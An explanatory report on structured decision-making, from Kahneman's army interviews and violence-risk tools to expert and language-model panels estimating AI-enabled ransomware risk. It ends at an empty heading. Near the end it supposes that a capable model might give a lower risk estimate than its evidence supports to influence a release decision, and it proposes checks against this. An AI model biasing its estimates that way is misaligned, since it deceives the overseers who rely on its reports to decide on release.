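In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, a 21-year-old lieutenant with a degree in psychology and mathematics, to design a new interview for combat soldiers. Until then, interviewers had chatted with each recruit for about fifteen minutes and predicted from the conversation where he would do well. When the army compared these predictions with the recruits' performance a few months later, the correlation was zero, according to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011).

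Kahneman had just read Meehl's book on clinical and statistical prediction. He picked six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride". For each, he wrote factual questions about the recruit's life before enlistment. An interviewer might ask how often a recruit had been late for work rather than judge whether he seemed reliable. *Effective Interviewing* (2024), a reader's notes on Kahneman's account, reports that interviewers took the traits in a fixed order, scoring each on a five-point scale before starting the next.

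The interviewers disliked this so much that Kahneman feared a mutiny. In the Alliance for Decision Education's podcast interview *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, he remembers one complaining that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after scoring all six traits and rate how good a soldier the recruit would be.

The average of the six scores predicted the later performance reports much better than the old interview had. Surprisingly, the closed-eyes rating did just as well as the average, and the two together did better than either alone. Kahneman believes the army still uses a formula that combines them. He described the improvement as going from useless to "moderately useful" but gave no correlation, so it is hard to compare with later research.

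A rating that is only as good as the average can still add something if it makes different mistakes. If each of the two has a correlation v with later performance, and they have a correlation r with each other, their combined score has a correlation of

v × √(2/(1 + r))

Suppose v is 0.3. If the rating mostly repeats the six scores, with r = 0.7, the combination reaches 0.33. If the interviewers have noticed something the six scores missed, and r is only 0.3, it reaches 0.37. The gain is modest either way, but the rating takes an interviewer only a few seconds.

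Kahneman thinks delaying the overall rating improves it, because interviewers form an impression within minutes and spend the rest of the conversation justifying that impression. An early rating therefore contains little of what they learn later. This is plausible, but the army's results don't isolate the effect of the delay. The new interview also had different questions, defined traits and separate scores, and no group of interviewers asked the new questions but gave the overall rating first.

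Some of the improvement may have come from asking everyone the same factual questions. In *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982) tried replacing the army's individual interview with a questionnaire that recruits filled in as a group. It predicted commanding officers' and fellow soldiers' ratings of performance in basic training about as well as the interview did. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar recommended the questionnaire because it was cheaper.

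### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

More than sixty years after the army interviews, Kahneman and two business professors, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed a similar procedure for large business decisions. They describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in 2019. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of a case, which comes between the raw evidence and the final decision. For a board that is thinking of buying another company, the steps are:

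1. The board lists the aspects that matter before it has seen the evidence. There are usually six or seven, such as cost savings, the quality of the managers, hidden liabilities and cultural fit.
2. Assessors study each aspect separately and end each chapter of their report with a rating. The rating covers how strongly that chapter's evidence supports or counts against the purchase, leaving aside how important the topic is.
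3. Where possible, they rate the company against comparable cases instead of on an abstract scale.
4. At the meeting, the board takes one aspect at a time. Members consider the proposed rating individually, then discuss whether to accept or change it. Nobody comments on the purchase as a whole.
5. With all the ratings on display, the board discusses the purchase as a whole and votes.

The board can stop early if someone finds a fact that rules the purchase out, such as accounting fraud. It should also discuss any make-or-break aspect first. For example, if the purchase is for a new technology, the board should establish whether the technology works before discussing time to market.

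Most boards already receive a report divided into chapters, so scoring each chapter adds little work. But they usually go straight from reading the chapters to debating the deal, and by then someone has a story about why it is a good one. Sibony told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that it is much easier to approve an acquisition that looks great on every dimension than one with five great ratings, one acceptable rating and one that causes concern. People therefore tend to adjust the ratings that don't fit.

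Separate assessors make it harder for one general impression to affect every rating. A single team that writes all the chapters will find it difficult to forget the first when it rates the fifth. Sibony suggests having a human resources specialist assess the managers while another team assesses the business. The earlier formula for averaging experts also applies to dimensions. If six ratings have errors of the same size, and a shared impression gives those errors a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average is 76% of a single rating's error. If separate teams reduce the correlation to 0.1, the figure falls to 50%.

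Discussing the make-or-break aspect first saves work when the technology fails, but when the technology is brilliant, everyone goes into the next discussion impressed. Assessors should therefore hand in all their ratings before the board discusses any of them.

### Rating against comparable cases

Step three addresses a different problem: two people may use the same word or number to mean different things. According to the article, when several professionals in an organisation judge the same cases, their evaluations often differ by 50% or more. At a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol, readers could take a word like "strong" in a report as praise or as polite doubt, depending on what they already thought of the company.

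The firm now keeps a list of the dozens of company founders it has met. Committee members ask whether a new founder's technical skills rank with the best five or six on the list or in the second quarter, and convert the answer to a percentile. The firm then adds her to the list for later comparisons. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a summary from Kahneman's later book *Noise*, recommends using such a scale of known cases for recurring decisions. It also recommends taking an "outside view", based on how similar cases turned out, wherever possible.

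A percentile shows how a case compares with others, not whether it is good enough. A founder in the top tenth of a weak group may still be a bad investment, and a bridge that is safer than 90% of the bridges in its county may still need closing. When a case must meet an absolute standard, assessors should rate it against that standard. Comparing it with other cases can help them apply the standard consistently.

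Kahneman also says in the podcast that he would avoid asking for probabilities wherever possible. He would rather ask people to rate how promising an investment is from one to seven than ask how likely it is to succeed, because they find it much easier to match an adjective to a scale. He may well be right that scales are easier, but nobody can later check whether "five out of seven" was correct. Without probabilities, an organiser loses calibration scores and everything that depends on them. It seems better to ask for a checkable quantity on each dimension that has one, and to use a scale for the rest.

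### What has been tested

No controlled test of the whole protocol appears to have been published. Members of the venture capital firm said it saved time and had led them to a distinctly better decision in several cases, but the article says quantitative effects "will take years to assess". Kahneman and Sibony explained to the Washington Post that companies make few decisions of this size and that the outcomes are hard to compare. They called their own experience encouraging but anecdotal.

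The case for the protocol therefore rests on research into its parts, mainly research on job interviews. According to the article, dozens of studies show that hiring decisions are more accurate when interviews are structured. This is relevant because an interviewer who takes a liking to a candidate makes the same kind of mistake as a board that takes a liking to a deal. But in structured interviews, interviewers usually ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on defined scales. Those features could explain the gain in accuracy even if interviewers formed an overall opinion in the first minute.

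Employers also hire many people for similar jobs and can find out which traits matter. A board that buys one company every few years has to guess which six or seven aspects to rate. If it leaves out the one that makes the deal fail, rating the others separately won't help, and the scores may make the board more confident than it should be.

The protocol also departs from the army's procedure at the last step. The army put the final intuitive rating into a formula with the six scores. In the protocol, the ratings inform a vote, and the article advises against giving them explicit weights, because executives reject mechanical decisions and because the aspects may interact. The board is therefore free to ignore the ratings. The army found that intuition worked well as a seventh score, which is not evidence that intuition should decide how to use the other six.

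### Overall ratings of violence risk

Forensic psychiatry provides much better evidence on the last step, because clinicians there have scored thousands of people on separate items, given each person an overall rating, and later learned who became violent. Courts and hospitals ask these clinicians how likely a patient or offender is to be violent. The clinicians can use an actuarial tool, in which a formula turns item scores into a risk estimate, or structured professional judgment, in which they score a set list of items and then make the overall call themselves.

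The best-known tool of the second kind is the HCR-20, whose 20 items cover a person's history, present clinical state and future circumstances. The clinician scores each item 0 if it is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if present. In the current version, she also considers how relevant each item is to the person's risk (Gunenc et al., 2025). She then makes a final judgment, usually low, moderate or high. Following the manual, she also combines the items into a story that explains the person's violence. Kahneman distrusts coherent stories, but here the clinician at least scores the items first.

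In one survey, 90% of medium secure psychiatric units in the United Kingdom used such tools, according to *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)*, which also notes that the tools take a long time to complete. If the clinician's final judgment predicts no better than adding up the points, some of that time is wasted.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with a statistic called the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

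In a doctoral dissertation, *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, Chevalier (2017) compared the item total with the overall rating in 69 samples totaling 10,871 people. The average AUC was 0.70 for both. The difference was statistically significant in only eight samples, and the overall rating did better in five of those. Among the 28 samples that used a version of the HCR-20, the total did better in 14, the rating did better in 11, and the two were equal to two decimal places in three.

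Earlier reviews differed on whether a tool's item total or its overall rating predicted better. Chevalier cites Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 review of tools for predicting sexual violence, in which the item total of one structured tool separated reoffenders from others by 0.66 standard deviations (an AUC of about 0.68) and the overall rating by 0.46 (about 0.63). In a 2013 review of the HCR-20 in psychiatric hospitals, O'Shea and colleagues found a gap of 0.65 for the total (about 0.68) and 1.16 for the rating (about 0.79). Clinicians' judgment may have added more in hospitals because they see their patients every day.

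The clinicians' overall ratings did as well as the HCR-20 total, and this result is more favourable to the clinicians than it looks. An overall rating has only three grades, while the total can take 41 values, so many pairs of people get the same rating, and each such pair counts as only half right.

Their ratings also contained information that the total did not. In the 23 samples where Chevalier could put both the overall rating and the total into one statistical model, each step up in the rating multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.96 among people with the same total. If 20% of people with a certain total and a moderate rating reoffended, then about 11% of people with the same total and a low rating would reoffend, and about 33% of those with a high rating.

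That finding would matter to a parole board, but it comes from only a third of the samples. Chevalier points out that researchers may report this kind of analysis mainly when the rating adds something. She asked them for unpublished results but could not get them for every sample, so the finding may be too favourable. It agrees with what Kahneman found in the army, where the final rating also added something to an equally accurate average.

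### How well the ratings hold up in practice

Accuracy was lower in Chevalier's field studies, where practitioners made the assessments as part of their work, than in research studies. The average AUC in field studies was 0.65 for the total and 0.66 for the rating, compared with 0.71 for both in research studies. AUCs were also lower in larger samples, by about 0.02 for totals and 0.03 for ratings per additional 100 people, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

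A newer field study, *Predictive validity of SVR-20, RSVP, HCR-20, PCL-R, and clinician summary risk ratings* (2025), followed a nationwide group of men convicted of sexual offences. For violent reoffending, the clinicians' overall ratings had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the outcome and the length of follow-up. AUCs across all the measures ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, so the clinicians' ratings performed well but were not clearly the best. The assessments overestimated how many men would commit another sexual offence. An AUC cannot show this error because it measures only whether men who reoffended tended to score higher than men who didn't.

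Police officers seem to gain less from making the final judgment themselves. Ryland and colleagues (2025) combined 29 studies of risk tools used in policing, covering more than 256,000 people in nine countries, and found an average AUC of 0.67. Actuarial tools outperformed structured professional judgment, but the tools also contained different items, so the result doesn't show that the officers' final judgment caused the difference. Studies led by a tool's developers also reported notably better results than independent studies, which is a reason to be careful with any single tool's record.

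The evidence is firmer that either way of using the items beats unstructured judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, the newest meta-analysis of direct comparisons, covers 31 studies and 45,673 judgments. Item totals predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did, even after the analysis allowed for weaknesses in the studies. This result covers only totals, but overall ratings probably beat unstructured judgment too, since they do about as well as totals in Chevalier's samples. That is an inference from two separate sets of studies.

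All these tools rank people better than they sort them into groups. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites findings that 91% of the people whom such tools classed as low risk did not go on to offend, but only 41% of those classed as high risk did. A hospital that detained everyone in the high-risk group would be wrong about more than half of them, whether a clinician or a formula had classified them.

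### When people and formulas have the same information

In hiring and admissions, people are much worse than formulas at combining information about candidates into an overall judgment. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies in which experts and formulas combined the same information. For job performance, the formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 on average with the outcome and the experts' correlated 0.28, even though many of the experts knew the jobs and organisations well. The formulas therefore explained about 19% of the variation in job performance, and the experts about 8%.

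Inconsistency could produce a gap of this size without any expert having foolish priorities. Suppose that an interviewer gives test scores and references the same importance, on average, as the formula does, but varies from one candidate to the next with her mood and with whoever she saw last. If these variations have nothing to do with how the candidates turn out,

accuracy of her judgment = accuracy of the formula × consistency

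where consistency is the correlation between her ratings and the formula's results. A consistency of 0.64 would bring 0.44 down to 0.28. An interviewer who remembers a vivid anecdote about one candidate in five could easily be that inconsistent.

It isn't clear why clinicians who use the HCR-20 avoid this loss. Having just scored the same 20 items for everyone may keep their final rating close to the total, whereas many of the experts in Kuncel's studies went directly from a file of test results and interview notes to a verdict. Clinicians may also use facts outside those items, such as a specific threat against a specific person, while Kuncel and colleagues deliberately compared people and formulas on the same information. Finally, the HCR-20 total may be easier to match because it is a plain sum and not a formula fitted to past cases. That probably explains little, because plain sums usually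 predict nearly as well as fitted formulas.

If the first reason is the main one, Kuncel's result is a warning about overall calls in general but is weaker evidence about calls made after separate scoring. If the second is the main one, the final call is useful only when the judge knows something the scores leave out. A committee that sees only seven ratings on a slide has no such knowledge, so its discussion is more likely to make the call less consistent than to improve it.

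For decisions that recur, the safest course is to record both the computed score and the overall rating, then combine them by a rule fixed in advance. The army used this method, which Meijer and colleagues call mechanical synthesis. Human judgment still counts, and after a few dozen cases the organiser can check whether the overall rating adds information beyond the computed score. A single large decision allows no such check, so the choice of rule matters more.

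### An average, a minimum or an overall call

Suppose that engineers inspect old dams before the owners refill the reservoirs. They score seven aspects of each dam from 0 to 10, including the spillway, the stability of the slopes, internal erosion and the emergency plan. One possible rule requires an average of at least 6. Another requires at least 5 on every aspect. The rules can disagree in either direction:

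| | Dam A | Dam B | Dam C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the scores | 8 each | 5 each | 9 each |
| The seventh score | Internal erosion, 2 | Internal erosion, 5 | Emergency plan, 4 |
| Average | 7.1 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Average of at least 6 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| At least 5 on every aspect | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A sensible overall call | Repair before refilling | Look more closely | Refill once the plan is ready |

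Dam A has six good scores and one failing score, but its average passes. Even if internal erosion scored 0, the average would be 6.9 and the dam would still pass. But water that is carrying soil out of the embankment will destroy the dam however good the spillway is. Averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses. That is often reasonable for job candidates, since a brilliant programmer may be worth hiring despite often being late, but it is wrong for anything that fails at its weakest point.

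Giving the critical aspect more weight helps only up to a point. If the other aspects all score 8, a 2 for internal erosion brings the average below 6 only when internal erosion has more than a third of the total weight. Three aspects cannot each have more than a third, so if three are critical, no set of weights ensures that a 2 on any one of them will bring the average below 6. If the dam could fail in three or more ways, the owner needs to set a minimum score for each critical aspect.

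The drawback of minimums is that they are sensitive to mistakes. Suppose that all seven aspects of a dam are really sound, but each has a 5% chance of getting a score below 5 by mistake, independently of the others. The chance that a sound dam fails the inspection is

1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 30%

and with 15 aspects it would be 54%. An average is much more forgiving, because one mistaken score moves it only a little. The remedy is to measure each aspect better. If three engineers score each aspect independently and the majority decides whether it meets the minimum, the chance of failing a sound dam drops to about 5%. Their errors will not be fully independent in practice, so the real improvement would be smaller.

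Minimums also put pressure on the assessor whose score decides the outcome. If an engineer knows that six aspects have passed and that her 4 for internal erosion will keep the reservoir empty, she has a strong reason to reconsider it and raise it to a 5. She may not recheck a 5 that should have been a 4. This is another reason to keep assessors apart and have them submit their scores before anyone knows the others.

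Dam B passes every minimum but is mediocre on every aspect. This matters if small weaknesses add up, as when a slightly undersized spillway raises the water level against a slightly unstable slope. Requiring a minimum score on each aspect and a minimum average would catch dams A and B, but it would also delay dam C over a document that somebody could finish in a week. Assessors making an overall call can treat a missing plan differently from a leaking embankment, and can set a condition instead of giving a verdict. The Mediating Assessments Protocol leaves the final step to judgment so that assessors can account for such interactions and exceptions.

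The protocol's make-or-break aspects are effectively minimums, though the article does not tell boards to set a failing score in advance. Without one, a board that badly wants a deal can look at the rating and then decide that the problem was never a deal-breaker. It would be safer to set the minimums before the assessors start work and leave the remaining aspects to judgment.

The committee then has to decide whether its overall call may overturn a failed minimum. If members have a good reason to overturn it, such as a new test showing that the leak was rainwater, the engineers can score internal erosion again and the dam will pass under the ordinary rule. Without new evidence about the failing aspect, the argument for going ahead usually consists of the other six scores, which have no bearing on whether the embankment will hold.

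## Expert panels on AI risk so far

Most tests measure whether a model can solve set problems, so a committee that scores a model's hacking ability from 0 to 10 still has to judge how much that ability would help a real criminal. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has asked two panels of specialists to estimate this numerically, using the IDEA protocol.

### A two-hour pilot

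*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) reported the first panel. The panel considered one step of an attack on a large company, creating working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that a criminal group would have a 25% chance of doing this without AI. The panel estimated the group's chance if it could use a language model of a given ability.

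The organisers described that ability using Cybench, a benchmark (standard test set) of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts saw five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss the answers, and two and a half to revise.

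SaferAI invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, but two of them could not attend and two left after an hour. The organisers then threw out the answers of two more, who had misread the question. Only five people's answers covered all five puzzles, three from one discussion group and two from the other. These are the revised estimates for the first three puzzles, including those of the two people who left:

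| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |

The two groups nearly agreed about the easiest puzzle but disagreed more about the harder ones. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much, because real malware has to handle many connected problems at once and few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which later used the pilot's data, reports that the groups' averages differed by a mean of 16.6 percentage points across the five puzzles.

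More puzzle results could not have settled this argument, because the groups disagreed about what such results mean. Murray and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people.

It is unclear whether the discussions caused the split. Before anyone discussed the first puzzle, Group A's answers ranged from 27% to 35%, and two of Group B's three answers were already lower, at 25% and 25.5%. The third member of Group B began at 75% and dropped to 30% after the discussion, which probably cleared up a misunderstanding. But Group A's answers narrowed to between 28% and 29% in a few minutes, and it is hard to believe the members learned that much in that time.

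In the pooled estimates, the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The pilot calculated confidence intervals for these estimates, but the five participants had settled on two positions through discussion, so they provided fewer than five independent opinions. As with any divided panel, it would be better to report the two positions separately.

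The experts also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, none of which the organisers had specified in advance. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Shuffling them would have easily fixed this. Solving time was also only a rough measure of difficulty. The three remaining members of Group A lowered their average estimate for the third puzzle, although it had taken humans three times as long as the second, and one member called it more tedious than creative.

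### Fifty estimates from each expert

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a much larger exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack and convened a human panel for one of them, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The panel estimated ten factors, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at various steps and the damage. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, one for each factor at each of five levels of AI ability. They used the four-step format, gave reasons, and could revise their estimates in a second round.

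The experts worked in their own time. Between rounds, they met online for a discussion run by superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. To reduce the work, the organisers left out steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even so, one such risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, according to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper.

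That may be why so few people took part. The organisers approached 43 specialists with a record in the field or experience of similar studies, and nine accepted. People who volunteer for weeks of work on AI risk may be more worried about it than those who decline, or they may have more time. One short question in the invitation would have given some idea of how the two groups differed.

Some of the answers look careless. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, and the organisers think the expert may have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability on one factor. The experts left 13% of the spaces for reasons blank, and the reasons they did write averaged 234 characters, or about 40 words, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Shorter questionnaires would probably have produced better reasons.

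Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts were suitably uncertain by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between her best estimates and the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert at 0.8 tended to give wider ranges where she disagreed more with the group. For an expert at 0.08, the width of the ranges had little relation to how much she disagreed.

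The organisers take this as a sign that some experts adjusted their ranges properly and others may have been over- or underconfident, but it is weak evidence of either. An expert who knows something her colleagues don't should be both far from the average and confident, and the organisers accept that all nine experts may be far from the truth. Some correlation would also arise anyway, because answers in the hundreds tend to have both wider ranges and bigger gaps between experts than answers in the tens. The organisers could tell who was overconfident only by asking questions with known answers.

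The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no ceiling. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's ability. The risk model's assumed baseline without AI was 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. For the most capable AI, the panel's final medians were 30 groups and 400 attempts per group, or 12,000 in total. The first-round averages were 52 and 524, or about 27,000. Revision between the rounds explains some of that gap, but a few very high answers probably explain more, so the choice between an average and a median can matter as much as what the experts learn from each other.

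All the estimates assume that no safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI. This simplification was defensible because determined people could still get around the filters on leading models. For a release decision, though, someone would have to multiply the result by the chance that the safeguards fail, which the panel was not asked to estimate. The organisers also left out how defenders might respond. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the results as a guide to which risks and attack steps deserve attention first.

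### How one expert can set the average

A computer combined the nine experts' estimates by repeating the same calculation many times. Each time, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the yearly damage. This was equal weighting, because each expert was equally likely to be picked.

Calculating with one expert's answers at a time keeps each expert's estimates together, which can change the result considerably. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups to make 100 attempts each and another expects 100 groups to make 1,000 each. Their totals are 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, which average 50,500. Averaging each factor first gives 55 groups making 550 attempts each, or 30,250 in total. This total is lower because it doesn't reflect that the expert who expects more groups also expects more attempts from each.

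Even with equal weights, one expert can largely determine the mean. If eight experts put the yearly damage at $10 million and the ninth puts it at $1 billion, the mean is $120 million, and the ninth expert's estimate accounts for 93% of it. Something similar may have happened in the ransomware panel, where the mean of the humans' simulated results was above the middle half of those results. A decision maker who saw only the mean would not know how few experts it depended on.

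Performance weighting might have reduced such an expert's influence, or given her all the weight if she had done best on the seed questions. Either way, her weight would have been based on evidence about her judgment. Murray and colleagues gave the experts simple calibration exercises, but used them for training and not to set weights. The pilot also used plain averages. The only AI study in this report so far that used Cooke's weights applied them to language models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from applying them to a panel estimating harm.

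### Who counts as an expert

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that, to get meaningful estimates, a panel needs people who know both how criminals break into companies and what current AI models can do. They said such people are even rarer than ordinary domain experts, who are already scarce.

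The shortage is visible in the overlap among the people involved in these studies. Three of the nine named participants in the pilot later co-authored the ransomware study, and one of the pilot's co-authors was himself a participant. Mario Fritz worked on both the ransomware study and *Scalable Delphi*. Four of the workshop paper's eleven authors are from SaferAI. This overlap is not improper in a young field, but it makes agreement between the studies weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected groups had run them.

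Panels could use skilled forecasters instead of specialists. Workshop participants noted that some forecasters without specialist training can compete with specialists on certain estimates, but doubted that this would hold for highly technical questions about new AI abilities. In the ransomware study, superforecasters only ran the discussion. An organiser could also have them answer the questions, separately from the specialists, and compare the two sets of answers. If forecasters who had read the specialists' reasons did as well as the specialists on seed questions, a panel would need specialists mainly to supply reasons, which takes much less of their time.

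Alternatively, a security specialist could estimate how often attackers fail at a given step because they lack a skill, and an AI specialist could estimate how often a model supplies that skill. But neither would be well placed to notice if the two estimates were inconsistent. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread among specialists in other fields, so the shortage of people who know both fields may ease.

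They also think that experts are used so heavily partly because the tests are poor. If developers measured how much their models help people with realistic tasks, panels would have less to guess. The pilot supports this view, because its two groups mostly argued about how to interpret a test that was not designed to measure risk.

### Panels of language models

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine risk models but had human estimates for only one of them. For the other eight, it simulated experts by writing descriptions of five security specialists with different backgrounds and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate every factor as each specialist might. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. Murray and colleagues report that AI available in late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but that finding rests mostly on a language model's estimates.

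They could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware questions. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, a panel that was 70% lower on both the number of groups and the attempts per group would put total attempts 91% lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The human estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

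The simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder puzzle would add less risk than one able to solve only an easier puzzle. This contradicts the set-up, because the instructions stated that the stronger AI could also solve the easier puzzles. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and a second round did not noticeably improve their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware panel with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, again using five personas and two rounds. Their final medians for the most capable AI were:

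| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Groups × attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

On this rough calculation, the two simulated panels differ by a factor of 19. Both gave similar reasons, such as limits on the market for ransomware and pressure from the police, so an organiser could not tell from the reasons which panel to believe. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were far above the humans' estimates, whereas those of SaferAI's simulated experts tended to be below them, so no standard correction would make language models' estimates match those of humans.

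The comparison with the pilot is just as problematic, because a language model can look accurate by agreeing with either side when human experts are split. SaferAI's simulated experts resembled the more cautious human group, while GPT-5.1 resembled the other group, with an average difference of 5 percentage points.

Changing the persona makes much less difference than changing the model. In the first round of the repeated ransomware study, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the exchange of views, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five experts. If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five removes only about 4% of the error, by the earlier formula for averaging experts. Lorenz and Fritz sensibly recommend judging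 uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models, rather than from the final spread.

### A misreading that the majority shared

One question in the repeated study, about the average ransom, shows how a simulated panel can reproduce the faults of a human Delphi panel. The background sheet listed an average payment of $550,000, with 30% of victims paying. The organisers wanted the average among victims who pay, but the wording also allowed the average over all victims, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The human panel used the first reading, while four of the five personas in each simulated panel used the second.

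The mediator, also a language model, then reported the group's results and mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher. In the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, the persona with the intended reading cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the corresponding persona kept its estimate and correctly explained that the others seemed to be mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

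Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a question before answering. There was no hint of it in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's written reasons. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

The best argument for simulated panels is that they are cheap to repeat. A full run of the ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, so an organiser can afford to rerun it with different wording, remove a piece of evidence to see which estimates depend on it, or add new evidence later. Testing a draft questionnaire on a few language models could also expose ambiguities before nine specialists spend time on it. This use doesn't depend much on whether the models' estimates are accurate.

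### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody knows how many ransomware attempts a future AI will cause, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took published scores of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the others. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

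Correlation can overstate accuracy here, because it would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly half the true score. The average errors, between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, are more informative and still good. Predicting the average of the other systems gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

On BountyBench, though, much of the panels' correlation with the actual scores came from differences between tasks. The benchmark scores systems separately on finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, and systems that repaired 90% of the flaws they were given found no more than 12.5% of those they looked for. Predicting each score from the other systems' average on the same task gave a correlation of 0.79. Within each task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71, compared with at least 0.95 overall.

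To test for memorization, Lorenz and Fritz prompted the models for each Cybench score without any background information. The errors were about three to four times as large as with that information, so memorization alone does not explain the results.

The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. This is a serious weakness for release decisions, because reviewers often care more about how bad things could plausibly get than about the best estimate.

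Even perfect predictions of benchmark scores would be weak evidence that the panel can estimate harm. In the test, the panel could see the scores of up to 22 other systems on the same benchmark. One persona, for example, placed a model between two others and predicted a score between theirs. Nobody has a comparable list of past AI releases with the number of attacks each caused. Harm also depends on how many criminals choose to use the model and how defenders react, which benchmarks don't measure.

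The test also doesn't resemble the situation in which developers need the estimates, when a new model may be more capable than any before it. On CyberGym, the third benchmark, the largest deviation came when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel had seen. A panel may therefore estimate poorly for more capable models even if it does well within the range it has seen.

Lorenz and Fritz present the benchmark test as one that any reliable estimator should pass, and accept that passing it is not final proof. A failure would have been a good reason to reject simulated panels, but since they passed, there is reason to test them on questions closer to the real ones.

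### AI systems judging AI risk

Jackson and colleagues also object that the systems making the estimates belong to the same family as the systems under assessment, a problem they call epistemic circularity. If language models share a mistaken view of what such models can do, a panel of them will repeat the mistake. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, and models trained on much the same text may make many of the same errors.

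The other danger is that a capable model could give a lower estimate than its evidence supports if it can tell that the answer will influence whether a developer releases a similar model. These studies offer no evidence that this has happened, and SaferAI's simulated experts gave low estimates because they doubted that puzzles reveal much about real attacks. But an organiser who saw only the numbers could not distinguish honest doubt from bias.

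A developer can reduce both dangers without giving up simulated panels by including models from rival companies and older, less capable models, and by having humans make the final estimates. If the newest model gives much lower risk estimates than the others on the same evidence, someone should find out why. Comparing models would not catch an error they all share, which only human judgment or measured outcomes can reveal.

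Workshop participants also worried about legitimacy, because policymakers may trust a human panel more than a language model even if the model forecasts better. That preference is reasonable for now, since a human expert can answer questions in public about her reasons and lose her reputation if they were bad.

### How to check an estimate before the harm occurs

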